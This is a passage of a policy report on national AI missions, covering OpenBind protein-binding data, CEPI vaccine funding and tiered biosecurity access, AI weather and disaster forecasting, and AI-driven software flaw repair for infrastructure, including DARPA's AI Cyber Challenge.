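The project, which the government has backed with up to £8 million, works at Diamond Light Source, a research facility in Oxfordshire that produces very bright X-rays. Automated equipment makes variants of a molecule and adds them to crystals of a protein. X-rays show where each molecule sits in the protein, and separate experiments measure how tightly it binds. An AI model trained on many of these paired measurements of position and binding strength can learn to predict which untested molecules are worth making.

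OpenBind released its first data and model in May 2026, free for anyone to use. The data show 699 compounds attached to one protein from EV-A71, a virus that causes hand, foot and mouth disease, and include the binding strength for 601 of them, according to the University of Oxford. This is one of the largest public datasets for a single protein, but success with one protein is weak evidence of how well a model will do with others. OpenBind plans to add more proteins and hold blind tests, in which modellers predict results before seeing them. Those tests will be much better evidence of a model's performance than the size of the dataset.

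At the launch, the UK government's *UK to become world leader in drug discovery* set a goal of more than 500,000 structures and binding measurements over five years, or about 8,300 a month. Diamond counts 800 measurements in the first seven months, about 114 a month, so the target average is roughly 73 times the rate so far. The early months were spent partly on building the equipment, so they are a poor guide to its final speed. Even so, £8 million in funding may not be enough, and the government always hoped that companies and charities would add to it.

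OpenBind probably provides data that would not otherwise be public. Drug companies have similar data but keep most of it private, and few have a reason to give away half a million measurements. Because the results are free, a laboratory in Brazil or Kenya can use them as easily as one in Oxford.

### Will peacetime tools work in a pandemic?

Ministers argue that tools built for ordinary medicine and readied "in peacetime" will also be available against a pathogen with pandemic potential. OpenBind gives this argument some support. Its first protein comes from a virus, and it produced the data with a consortium seeking antiviral drugs. Future targets include Covid-19, dengue and Zika as well as cancer. A team that uses the equipment every week will also respond faster in an emergency than one that keeps it in storage.

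The Bundibugyo response is stronger evidence, although it concerns vaccines. Oxford's candidate uses a vaccine technology that CEPI had invested in before the outbreak, which is partly why the Serum Institute could produce it quickly. The first vaccine to enter the efficacy trial, in October, was Ervebo, which regulators had already licensed against the Zaire virus. Nobody yet knows whether it protects people against Bundibugyo, but its existing safety record helped it reach the trial sooner.

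The claim is much weaker for the later stages. The Bundibugyo vaccines reached safety trials in 80 days, so in a sense they met the UK's 100-day "trial-ready" standard, but thousands of people still died without an approved vaccine. The comparison is a little unfair to the mission, because a new drug usually takes years to reach trials, whereas vaccine makers can often put a new antigen (the part of a virus that the immune system learns to recognise) into a familiar design. Cutting those years to 100 days would be an extraordinary achievement, but patients would still have to wait for trials and approval.

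CEPI's *Roadmap to accelerate access to Bundibugyo virus vaccines published* (2026) gives an idea of how much work vaccine access involves that binding predictions don't help with. Regulators have to agree on the order of approvals, and someone has to accept liability for vaccine injuries. Funders have to decide who gets the first doses if the epidemic crosses a border. Health services need to be able to store and give the doses, and communities need reasons to trust them.

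Ministers could have more of the later stages completed before an outbreak. A revised target might be that, by 2030, two antiviral drugs for each of five dangerous virus families have passed safety trials, doses are in storage and hospitals are ready to test them. Doctors could then go straight to a trial in patients when an outbreak began. Rwanda started a vaccine trial within 10 days of detecting Marburg virus in 2024, which CEPI credits to the availability of experimental doses and preparation across the health system. The stockpile would be a gamble, because a drug for a whole virus family might not work against a new member, but it would address a known cause of delay. The mission would also have a protective purpose and an obvious customer in a public health agency.

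### Pooling money through CEPI

A middle power can help fund vaccines through CEPI instead of developing its own for every threat. Governments and charities founded CEPI in 2017, and it has raised more than $4.25 billion and supported over 50 vaccine candidates. CEPI (2026) announced that in September 2026 the UK pledged up to £100 million towards CEPI's next five-year plan and Norway pledged one billion kroner, about $106 million. The European Union has committed €73.7 million for 2026 and 2027, according to CEPI, and Singapore is also contributing.

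Pooling money lets countries with small budgets fund more than one approach. CEPI funded three vaccines against Bundibugyo, each using a different technology, which few middle powers would have done alone for a disease with no cases at home. Its next plan covers about three-quarters of the virus families that the WHO considers high-risk. Pooling also reduces the risk of duplication, because one organisation can see what every partner is doing.

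CEPI's AI work includes a test of vaccine design for H5N1 bird flu. Houston Methodist Research Institute in Texas uses AI to design an antigen that should work against many H5 strains. The Serum Institute produces one vaccine with that antigen and another with the natural version. The UK Health Security Agency tests both in ferrets, and the British medicines regulator confirms their potency. The exercise will show whether the AI design protects animals better and where work stalls between institutions.

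CEPI is also building the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a platform of AI agents that should connect threat monitoring, vaccine design, trial planning and regulatory paperwork. It could save time at several stages, including the later ones that the UK mission omits. Technical development has only just begun, so nobody knows yet how many days it will save.

CEPI has neither the resources nor the mandate to lead on disease surveillance, and it relies on partners to buy and deliver vaccines, so a country that contributes to CEPI could still sensibly direct a national mission at these tasks. South Korea has run a pilot exercise with CEPI on carrying out the 100 Days Mission nationally, but none of its twelve K-Moonshot missions is about pandemics.

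The pooled effort is also fragile. IPPS's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*, published in January 2026, found that the 100-day target was not yet achievable in many areas, that investment was falling, and that the work depended on a few funders. Lurie and Kelland consider the goal within reach, but they work for the organisation that proposed it. CEPI sought $128 million for a single outbreak, more than half the $240 million that the UK, Norway and Ethiopia pledged for its whole next plan. The independent secretariat that tracks progress will close in February 2027, although IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* says a successor will take over. With so few funders, each middle power's contribution probably matters more than its size suggests.

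### Dual use and tiered access

Developing medicines faster and misusing biology require some of the same knowledge. Evaluators worry that general-purpose chatbots might help a person with little training understand and plan work that would otherwise need an expert. They also worry that specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein data, might help a skilled person design something new. The most sensitive biological data connect changes in a pathogen's genes to how it behaves in people, because a model could learn from them to predict which changes would make the pathogen more dangerous. Vaccine designers want some of the same data to anticipate how a virus will evolve.

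Recent assessments give cause for concern but don't establish how large the danger is. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. Among the most capable specialised tools, 23 per cent had high potential for misuse, and more than 60 per cent of those were fully open source. Only 3 per cent of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. These figures describe how the tools might be misused, but don't measure whether someone could carry out the laboratory work, which takes materials, practice and time. AI has also improved since the assessments.

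Tiered access is a compromise between closing data completely, which would hold back vaccine developers, and opening it completely, which would make it impossible to recall. The checks on a user become stricter as the material becomes more dangerous. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, describe how this should work for CEPI's platform. A health official who wants a ranking of current threats might need only an account, while a scientist who wants the riskier design tools would have to pass a more demanding check. CEPI has asked RAND, an American research institute, to identify ways people might misuse the platform, so that CEPI can decide which parts need the most protection.

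CEPI plans further safeguards in case a user passes the checks dishonestly or an unauthorized person gains access to an account. Data owners will keep their data in separate places and let the platform use them there, which limits what a single thief could take. CEPI will assess models before adding them, and a separate AI agent may watch for suspicious activity. Carter and Olsen acknowledge that no ready-made solutions or established best practices exist for biological AI, and much of the design could change. CEPI's broader biosecurity policy requires the people it funds to protect sensitive data and assess whether their work could produce a virus with greater epidemic potential.

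Wittmann and colleagues published their main findings on DNA screening, but a non-profit organisation holds the most sensitive data and code and vets anyone who requests access. This lets other scientists check the work without making the sensitive details public.

Deciding whom to trust is probably the hardest part. A rule that accepts only famous universities would exclude many of the laboratories closest to new outbreaks. At a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, participants told CEPI that decisions about trusted users should reflect local circumstances and be made by representative, transparent bodies. Access also requires computing power. *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness* describes the network of regional computing centres that CEPI wants to set up to provide it, and a middle power could host one of them.

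A six-week background check would use up almost half of the 100 days, so governments could vet researchers and laboratories before an outbreak and repeat the checks every year or so. OpenBind has chosen to give everyone access, which seems reasonable for measurements of how possible medicines attach to a virus protein. But it can't withdraw data after people have downloaded them, so it should assess each new group of proteins before releasing the data.

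## Disaster prediction missions

AI has already improved the weather forecasts behind many disaster warnings, so a disaster mission can start from tools that work. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund jointly, runs an AI model every day alongside its older physics-based one. But what a new national mission would add is less clear, because some of the best models are now free, and because even a perfect forecast saves lives only if the people at risk hear about it and can act on it.

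### How an AI weather model works

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, one short step at a time. This takes a supercomputer. An AI model learns from past weather what usually happens next, without solving these equations.

Chantry (2023), in *AI models at ECMWF*, explains how developers train one. They take the state of the atmosphere at a random moment in the past, including the temperature, wind and humidity at about ten heights. A neural network, in effect a very long formula with around ten million adjustable numbers, predicts the state six hours later. The software then works out the squared error for each place and variable:

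**error = (actual value − predicted value)²**

It adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the total error, then repeats the process with another moment, until it has gone through decades of weather about a hundred times.

The trained model predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next six hours. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast. Errors can build up from step to step, so ECMWF gives its own model a second phase of training, in which the model forecasts up to three days ahead from its earlier predictions.

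Chantry put the cost of a physics-based forecast at about $90 and one from Pangu-Weather, an early AI model, at less than a cent. ECMWF's AI model uses roughly a thousand times less energy per forecast than a physics-based one, according to Gizmodo's *Europe's New AI Weather Model Is Faster, Smarter, and Free*. These figures leave out the step of estimating the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF does this by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short physics-based forecast, as its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains. Most AI models therefore still need a physics-based model for their starting point.

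ECMWF runs an AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and a physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The AIFS became operational in February 2025. An ensemble version, which makes many slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather, followed in July. The table compares the AIFS with the IFS using Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*.

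| Measure | AIFS compared with IFS |
|---|---|
| Most variables, up to 15 days ahead | Errors typically 5 to 15 per cent lower |
| Rain and snow | About 10 per cent better, a gain of half a day to a day |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Substantially better |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | Worse, because it makes them too weak |
| Width of a grid cell | 31 km, against 9 km |

A gain of one day means a six-day rain forecast from the AIFS is about as good as a five-day forecast from the IFS. ECMWF was assessing its own product, but advisers from its member states reviewed the results and agreed that AI forecasts were ahead on many measures. They also noted that the AI models' skill had fallen slightly over the previous year. In May, ECMWF (2026) announced a second version of the AIFS, which added forecasts of waves and snow cover.

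### Record-breaking weather

The worst disasters often involve weather that a place has never had before, which a model trained on past weather might miss. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model on every case in 2020 when heat, cold or wind over land broke the local record for that month, including more than 160,000 heat records. The physics-based model made smaller errors on these records at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records, and the more the heat exceeded the previous record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have trouble going beyond their training data and that nobody should yet rely on them alone for early warnings.

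Two studies from October 2026 argue that this comparison was unfair because the AI models and the physics-based model made different kinds of forecast. Suppose a town's record is 40°C, and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C. A model trained to minimise squared error does best by forecasting the average, 39°C, so it will never forecast a record here, even if it has correctly learned that one is 50 per cent likely. A physics-based model simulates one possible day, so it will sometimes forecast 42°C.

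An ensemble avoids the problem because some of its forecasts can include the record even if others don't. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles for 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for Google's WeatherNext 2. A routine statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9 to 16 per cent, so a weather service could avoid most of these misses without AI. The AI ensembles still did better than the corrected ensemble on scores that also penalise false alarms.

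Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one for heat and cold records at almost every forecast length. For wind, their lead shrank as the records became more extreme. With the older type of AI forecast, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the ranking of models could reverse when they changed only the dataset used as the truth. The results also depend on the score. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), physics-based models usually win when a test counts only the extremes that happened, and AI models usually win when it penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) re-examined the three models that Zhang and colleagues had tested and found that AI forecasts usually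 contained more information about extremes, including extreme rain.

AI ensembles now seem able to forecast unprecedented heat, but it is less clear that they can forecast unprecedented wind. Both ensemble studies cover a single year, and neither covers rain, which matters most for floods. Storm strength also remains difficult for AI to predict. When Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October 2026, Google's model predicted its path better than traditional models did, but the US National Hurricane Center's blend of several models predicted its strength better (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

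### ERA5 and the firms that trained on it

These models are trained mostly on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940 that ECMWF produces for the European Union's Copernicus programme. Weather observations are patchy, and the instruments have changed over the decades, so ECMWF feeds the observations into a single version of its physics-based model to fill the gaps and produce a consistent global record.

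ECMWF released ERA5 to the public in 2019, mainly as a tool for studying the climate. Two ECMWF scientists had already suggested using the data to predict weather with AI, in a 2018 paper that worked at a very coarse scale of about 500 km. Technology companies went much further within a few years. *Introducing the Anemoi training-ready version of ERA5* (Chantry, Buontempo and Raoult, 2025) lists the first three models in the table among those trained entirely on ERA5.

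| Model | Developer | Firm's home country | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | Nvidia | United States | ERA5 |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | China | ERA5 |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | United States (laboratory based in London) | ERA5 |
| WeatherNext 2 | Google | United States | ERA5, then more recent ECMWF data |

ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution* calls ERA5 the default training data for most of the world's leading AI weather models. European public money therefore shaped what American and Chinese firms built, although nobody planned ERA5 as an AI mission and the firms signed no agreement to cooperate. Europe also benefited, because the firms published their models, ECMWF tested them, and their success helped inspire ECMWF's own AI forecasting system, the AIFS.

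ERA5 was cheap by the standards of AI infrastructure, with a one-time computing cost that Chantry estimated at $7.4 million. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) cites a 2024 study that valued ERA5's benefit to society at more than €1 billion a year. Dividing one figure by the other would exaggerate the return, because the cost excludes staff, satellites and the decades of research behind the physics-based model. Firms could also have trained on the less detailed weather reconstructions that American and Japanese agencies publish. ERA5 probably made good AI forecasts arrive sooner, but it is unclear by how much.

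A middle power that wants to repeat this success should notice that ERA5 was complete, well documented, free and regularly updated before anyone knew what AI developers would do with it. ECMWF has since made it easier to use by releasing, in 2025, a version of about half a terabyte that developers can train on directly. ERA5's successor, ERA6, will have more than twice the detail, and its first data should appear towards the end of 2027.

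Firms may depend less on such records in the future. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) describes a model that learns directly from weather stations and live satellite images, although it still uses traditional weather reconstructions. ECMWF is testing a model that forecasts from observations alone. If these methods succeed, the most valuable public data may be the raw measurements, which national weather services collect.

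### What a national mission can still add

A middle power has little reason to start a mission to build another global weather model. In August 2026 Google released the code and trained weights of WeatherNext 2 and a related cyclone model for anyone to use, and ECMWF also gives away its AIFS model. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that, in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the cyclone model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) found that by September the model's live forecasts of hurricane tracks had been more accurate that year than the official American ones.

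Weather services that use free AI models still need to maintain them. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the physics-based system that supplies the starting point for AI forecasts. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) explain in *Farewell to the external AI models* that the upgrade improved the physics-based forecasts but made those of GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the existing AIFS worse, because developers had tuned all three to the older data. ECMWF retrained the AIFS and stopped running the outside models. A weather service that had simply downloaded GraphCast might have seen its forecasts get worse without knowing why.

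Some countries want people who can build and repair AI weather models, even if the models are no better than Google's. Germany, Canada and the United States each run their own. The expertise need not cost much. In 2023 ECMWF planned its AI work around the equivalent of about 15 full-time staff, though it also needed many specialised processors. European weather services share Anemoi, a free set of tools for training and running models, so none of them has to start from scratch.

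National work adds most where global models are weakest. A 31 km AIFS grid cell can contain several valleys, only one of which floods. WeatherNext 3 forecasts temperature on a 5 km grid, but a weather forecast alone doesn't show which streets will flood. To predict that, a government needs river gauges, detailed maps of the ground and records of past floods. Foreign firms may have no access to this data and little commercial reason to collect it. Google also directs WeatherNext 3 users to their national weather services for official warnings.

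### Floods, fires and earthquakes

Forecasting predicts an event before it begins, while early warning can also mean detecting one that has already begun and alerting people before it reaches them. The difference affects what a mission can offer. A forecast may give people days to prepare but is often wrong, while detection is usually more certain but may leave only minutes or seconds.

Floods can be both forecast and detected early. A rain forecast fed into a river model can give several days' notice, and a gauge upstream can confirm that the water is coming. AI has helped most with rivers that have no gauges. Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that their model could predict extreme river floods up to five days ahead about as reliably as a leading global system identified them on the day. Flash floods are harder to warn of because a small stream can rise within an hour of a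 storm whose exact position nobody could predict.

Forecasters can predict dangerous wildfire conditions, such as dry vegetation and strong wind, and power companies can use these forecasts to switch off risky lines. Forecasters can rarely predict where a fire will start, but AI can search satellite and camera images for the first smoke so that fire services know where to send crews.

Nobody can predict the time, place and size of a particular earthquake. Early warning works because an earthquake sends out a fast, weak wave at about 6 km a second and a more damaging one at about 3.5 km a second. If sensors near the source detect the first wave and phones sound an alarm 8 seconds after the earthquake begins, people in a town 100 km away get about 21 seconds to take cover, because the damaging wave takes about 29 seconds to reach them. It reaches a town 25 km away in about 7 seconds, before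 the alarm. Better AI could shorten the 8 seconds or estimate the earthquake's size more accurately, but the places that shake hardest will often get the least warning.

These differences are a problem for any mission to "predict disasters" in general, such as South Korea's small project covering heatwaves, floods and earthquakes. Six hours' notice is a reasonable target for many river floods but an impossible one for earthquakes.

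### Japan's disaster research programme

Japan has funded disaster research across ministries since 2014 through the Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP). The Cabinet Office runs SIP in phases of about five years, and each phase so far has had a disaster theme. The current phase began in 2023 with about 28 billion yen for its first year, shared among 14 themes. An equal split would give each theme about 2 billion yen that year, which is modest for a country with so many earthquakes, typhoons and floods.

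Most of the current disaster theme concerns how people use information. Its teams work on quickly seeing damage across a wide area, persuading residents to act on risk information, and sharing data among the police, fire service and armed forces. They also study how to use river basin storage to reduce flooding, and build computer simulations of disasters as they unfold.

The best-known product of the earlier phases is a data-sharing platform called SIP4D. After a disaster, one ministry has data on which roads are closed, another on which hospitals have power, and a local government on which shelters are open, often in incompatible formats. SIP4D converts the data so that responders can see it all on one map. Officials used it after the Kumamoto earthquakes of 2016, and the government now sends teams to disaster areas to make such maps.

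SIP research also helped the Japan Meteorological Agency to recognise lines of storm clouds that stay over the same area for hours and cause many of Japan's worst floods. Since 2021 the agency has told the public when such a line has formed, and since 2022 it has also tried to forecast these lines about half a day ahead, which is much harder. In 2024 only about one in ten of these forecasts came true. An unreliable forecast can still be useful to a hospital that needs time to move patients, but repeated false alarms may lead people to ignore later warnings.

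Reviewers assess each SIP theme every year, and the results influence its next budget. In the present phase, they assess five kinds of readiness: the technology, the business case, the rules, public acceptance and the supply of trained people. This is a better test than counting papers, because a warning tool can fail on any of the five. But a tool could score well on all five without evidence that it saves lives. Severe disasters are rare and differ greatly, so even a well-funded evaluator would struggle to make a fair comparison.

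In SIP, unlike in K-Moonshot, organisations responsible for responding to disasters take part in the research. SIP looks less like a mission in other ways. Its disaster theme has an end date and many useful projects, but no single public target such as a number of households warned.

### From a forecast to a safer household

A warning protects someone only if every step from forecast to response works. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that forecasters correctly predict 90 per cent of dangerous floods, officials issue timely warnings for 80 per cent of those, the warnings reach 70 per cent of the people at risk, and 60 per cent of the people reached can and do act on them. The system then protects 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 30 per cent, of the people in danger. Raising the share of floods predicted to 95 per cent would increase that to about 32 per cent, while raising the share of people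 reached from 70 to 90 per cent would increase it to about 39 per cent.

Bangladesh offers perhaps the strongest evidence that warnings and shelters together can save lives. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people there. The country then trained thousands of volunteers to spread warnings with megaphones and flags, and built shelters that people could reach on foot. Almost none of this work depended on advanced computing. Cyclone Sidr, also a very powerful storm, killed about 3,400 people in 2007. Warnings and shelters don't explain the whole decline, since the storms struck different places and the country had also built embankments and become less poor. But a fall this large is hard to explain without them.

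Estimates of the money saved are rougher. In 2019 the Global Commission on Adaptation, a group of public figures and experts, estimated that 24 hours' notice of a storm or heatwave reduces damage by 30 per cent. People can move cars and cattle in that time, but not houses. The figure is a rule of thumb, and a particular country could do much better or worse.

Rich countries with good forecasts still fail to warn people in time. In July 2021 floods killed more than 180 people in Germany, although a European system had warned of serious flooding days earlier. Many residents of the Ahr valley, where most of the victims died, got no clear instruction to leave in time. In October 2024 Spain's weather service issued its highest warning for parts of Valencia in the morning, but the regional government did not send an alert to phones until after eight in the evening. By then, water had trapped many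 people in cars, garages and ground-floor homes. The floods killed more than 220 people.

A more accurate model would probably have saved few of them. Germany's response included a system, already used in other countries, that sends a message to every compatible phone in an area. The policy instruments were regulation and purchasing. Valencia already had such a system, but officials used it too late. A mission could address that by setting in advance who sends an alert and at what water level, and by rehearsing the procedure every year.

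Better forecasts can still help when the other steps already work. The US National Hurricane Center used Google's model when it predicted that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica in 2025. Google DeepMind says this gave people there critical time to prepare. The claim is plausible, but Google has not estimated how many lives the extra time saved, and the Center's forecasters were also using other models. The Center's director told Meszaros that models' forecasts can change sharply from one update to the next, and that human forecasters turn them into steady guidance on the dangers people face.

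### Can attackers use forecasts and maps?

Weather forecasts have military uses. Allied commanders delayed the Normandy landings of June 1944 by a day on their forecasters' advice, and a better model could help a general choose when to fly drones or cross a river. But a middle power's mission would add very little to what large armed forces can already do, because they have their own weather services and anyone can now download Google's model. The added harm, H in the formula for a mission's net effect, is therefore small for weather forecasts and close to zero for flood and earthquake alerts.

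Detailed maps need more care. A map of which homes will flood is mainly useful to their residents, but one showing which substation's failure would cut power to three hospitals is useful to saboteurs as well as emergency planners. A platform such as SIP4D can create this risk by combining harmless pieces of information from several ministries. Governments can publish the dangers to homes and roads but give the combined map only to responders and the companies that own the equipment. They can do any vetting in advance, as for sensitive biological data.

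Attackers who broke into the alert system could also send false warnings or block real ones. In January 2018, an official in Hawaii sent phones a false missile warning by mistake, and the correction took 38 minutes. A mission that sends alerts to more phones should therefore pay to secure the system that sends them.

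## Infrastructure and cybersecurity missions

Flood alerts, power grids, water supplies, hospitals and railways all depend on software, so a flaw in one widely used program can endanger every one of them. AI now finds such flaws much faster than people can repair them. Before choosing a cybersecurity mission, a middle power should identify the slowest step between finding a flaw and removing the danger, and determine whether a mission could speed it up.

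| Step | What happens | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Somebody notices that a program mishandles certain inputs | Much faster |
| Confirmation | An expert reproduces the fault and judges how serious it is | Faster, but people still check many reports |
| Repair | The program's developers change the code | AI drafts repairs quickly, but developers have to review them |
| Testing | Developers and users check that the repair works and breaks nothing else | AI can run many tests, but not on equipment it can't reach |
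| Installation | Every organisation that uses the program updates its own machines | Very little where updates aren't automatic |

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best-measured public test of the first four steps is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran with its health counterpart, ARPA-H, from 2023 to 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the final from the teams' code and the organisers' records in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a common label for computer security reviews). Several of these researchers had competed in the final, some for the winning team.

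Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 48 scored tasks, drawn from 24 real open-source programs. Anyone may read and reuse the code of such programs, and volunteers maintain many of them. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them new variations on old ones, so that a model could not just reproduce a memorised answer. Eight tasks had no planted flaw and tested only whether the systems could find real ones.

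The scoring reflected how much developer time each result would save. Teams earned up to six points for a correct repair and up to two for proving that a flaw existed. Late submissions earned as little as half of those points, and teams that submitted many wrong answers lost part of their score.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Flaws planted | 63 |
| Planted flaws found by at least one team | 54 (86 per cent) |
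| Planted flaws repaired by at least one team | 43 (68 per cent) |
| Average time to submit a repair | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found in addition to the planted ones | 25, of which teams repaired 12 |
| Average cost per successful task | About $152 |

Most of these figures come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so older accounts give lower percentages. The count of real flaws comes from Zhang and colleagues and is higher than the 18 that DARPA announced at the time.

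The $152 is the average cost of a success, not of a repair. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any accepted result as a success, including a proof that a flaw exists or a correct verdict on a bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,360 successes. Most were probably repeats, since there were only 63 flaws and one failing system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. The teams repaired 43 planted flaws, which works out to about $8,300 per repair. A single good system would probably cost less, because the seven teams duplicated one another's work. Neither the $152 nor the $8,300 includes the two years of salaries spent building the systems.

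Some of the repairs were also wrong in ways that automatic tests missed. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI agents. Experts then read every repair that had passed all the automatic checks and found that 38 to 46 per cent were incorrect. One stopped an image program from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges. Others put a limit on an endless loop without fixing its cause. For the two highest-scoring teams, 16 to 21 per cent of repairs were incorrect. The more accurate teams tended to test each repair against several examples of the flaw, run the repaired program on random inputs, or have a model criticise the result.

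Reliability mattered more than clever methods. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80 per cent more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running while others broke down. Those systems may have failed because one very large program filled their disks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run without failures. This is encouraging for middle powers, which can more easily pay for careful engineering than for a new frontier model. South Korean institutions already have some of the expertise, since Samsung Research and two of the country's universities were part of Team Atlanta.

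### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

The contest used models from 2025. A later review with the same short title, *SoK* (2026), concludes that by November 2026 AI agents had found, confirmed and repaired flaws in real software without human help, and checked their own repairs. Models that anyone can download have trailed the leading ones by only months, so attackers will soon have similar tools.

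The AI company Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, including many that no outside firm had checked. The maintainers had repaired 629, about 12 per cent of the reported flaws and less than 2 per cent of the possible ones. Anthropic doesn't track how many users have installed the repairs.

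The 12 per cent figure probably overstates the problem somewhat, because some reports were recent and others concerned flaws that a maintainer might reasonably leave alone. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude considered 91.5 per cent of them serious, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. Garrity's employer, a security company, sells help with deciding which flaws to fix first, but the ratings are public and the gap is large.

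Even so, people have almost certainly become the bottleneck. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, reports that some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs. Firms fixing their own code moved much faster, using another Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They seem to have been faster mostly because they have engineers they can order to install repairs, whereas volunteers have to read strangers' reports in their spare time.

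AI also gives those volunteers more to read. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a warning that AI coding tools create extra review work for projects that often have no reliable funding. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Such filtering saves maintainers a lot of time, but it needs funding.

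Opinions differ on how good AI-written repairs are. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviewed a co-author of a study whose headline result was that half of the AI-written repairs didn't work. People write faulty repairs too. According to *Drishti* (2026), AI agents taking one large test found 18 incomplete repairs that 15 projects had already released. A sensible mission would therefore have experts review important repairs whether a person or a model wrote them.

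### Why infrastructure is slow to install repairs

A software patch protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the attack exploited. Better AI for finding or fixing flaws would not have helped those trusts, because the patch already existed.

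Operators of essential services often have good reasons for delay:

- **Power:** Grid equipment can stay in use for decades, longer than its maker issues updates, and operators can't restart a control system whenever they like.
- **Water:** Treatment has to continue day and night, and a small water company may have nobody who specialises in computer security.
- **Hospitals:** A hospital usually can't change the software in a scanner until the manufacturer approves the update, and doctors may need the scanner in the meantime.
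- **Transport:** A railway has to show that changed signalling software is still safe before trains run on it.

American experience since the AI Cyber Challenge suggests that better tools alone won't remove these obstacles. DARPA has tried to introduce the finalists to infrastructure operators, but Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were enough, and others wanted help but couldn't get permission. The biggest success was a medical device project in which the runner-up, Trail of Bits, worked with the US health department, hospitals and their suppliers.

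Operators can't install every patch at once, but they may not need to. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of security flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. Defenders knew of real attacks on only 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 per cent. That count must be too low, since some attacks go unnoticed, but it suggests that operators can avoid much of the danger by fixing a small, well-chosen share of flaws. Where no repair is possible, they can disconnect a machine from the internet, limit who may log in and keep records that reveal an intruder. These measures also work against flaws nobody has found yet.

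### The outages of November 2026

Installing repairs faster also increases the risk that a faulty one will cause an outage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. A series of failures in November 2026 raised the question of whether the rush to repair flaws found by AI was causing similar problems. The table lists the causes reported in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

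| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools | A server upgrade failed, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Communications, halting US departures for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Bank transactions | A software bug |
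| 17 November | Apple | App Store, music and support services | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | Scheduled maintenance, according to the agency; security repairs, according to the director of national intelligence |

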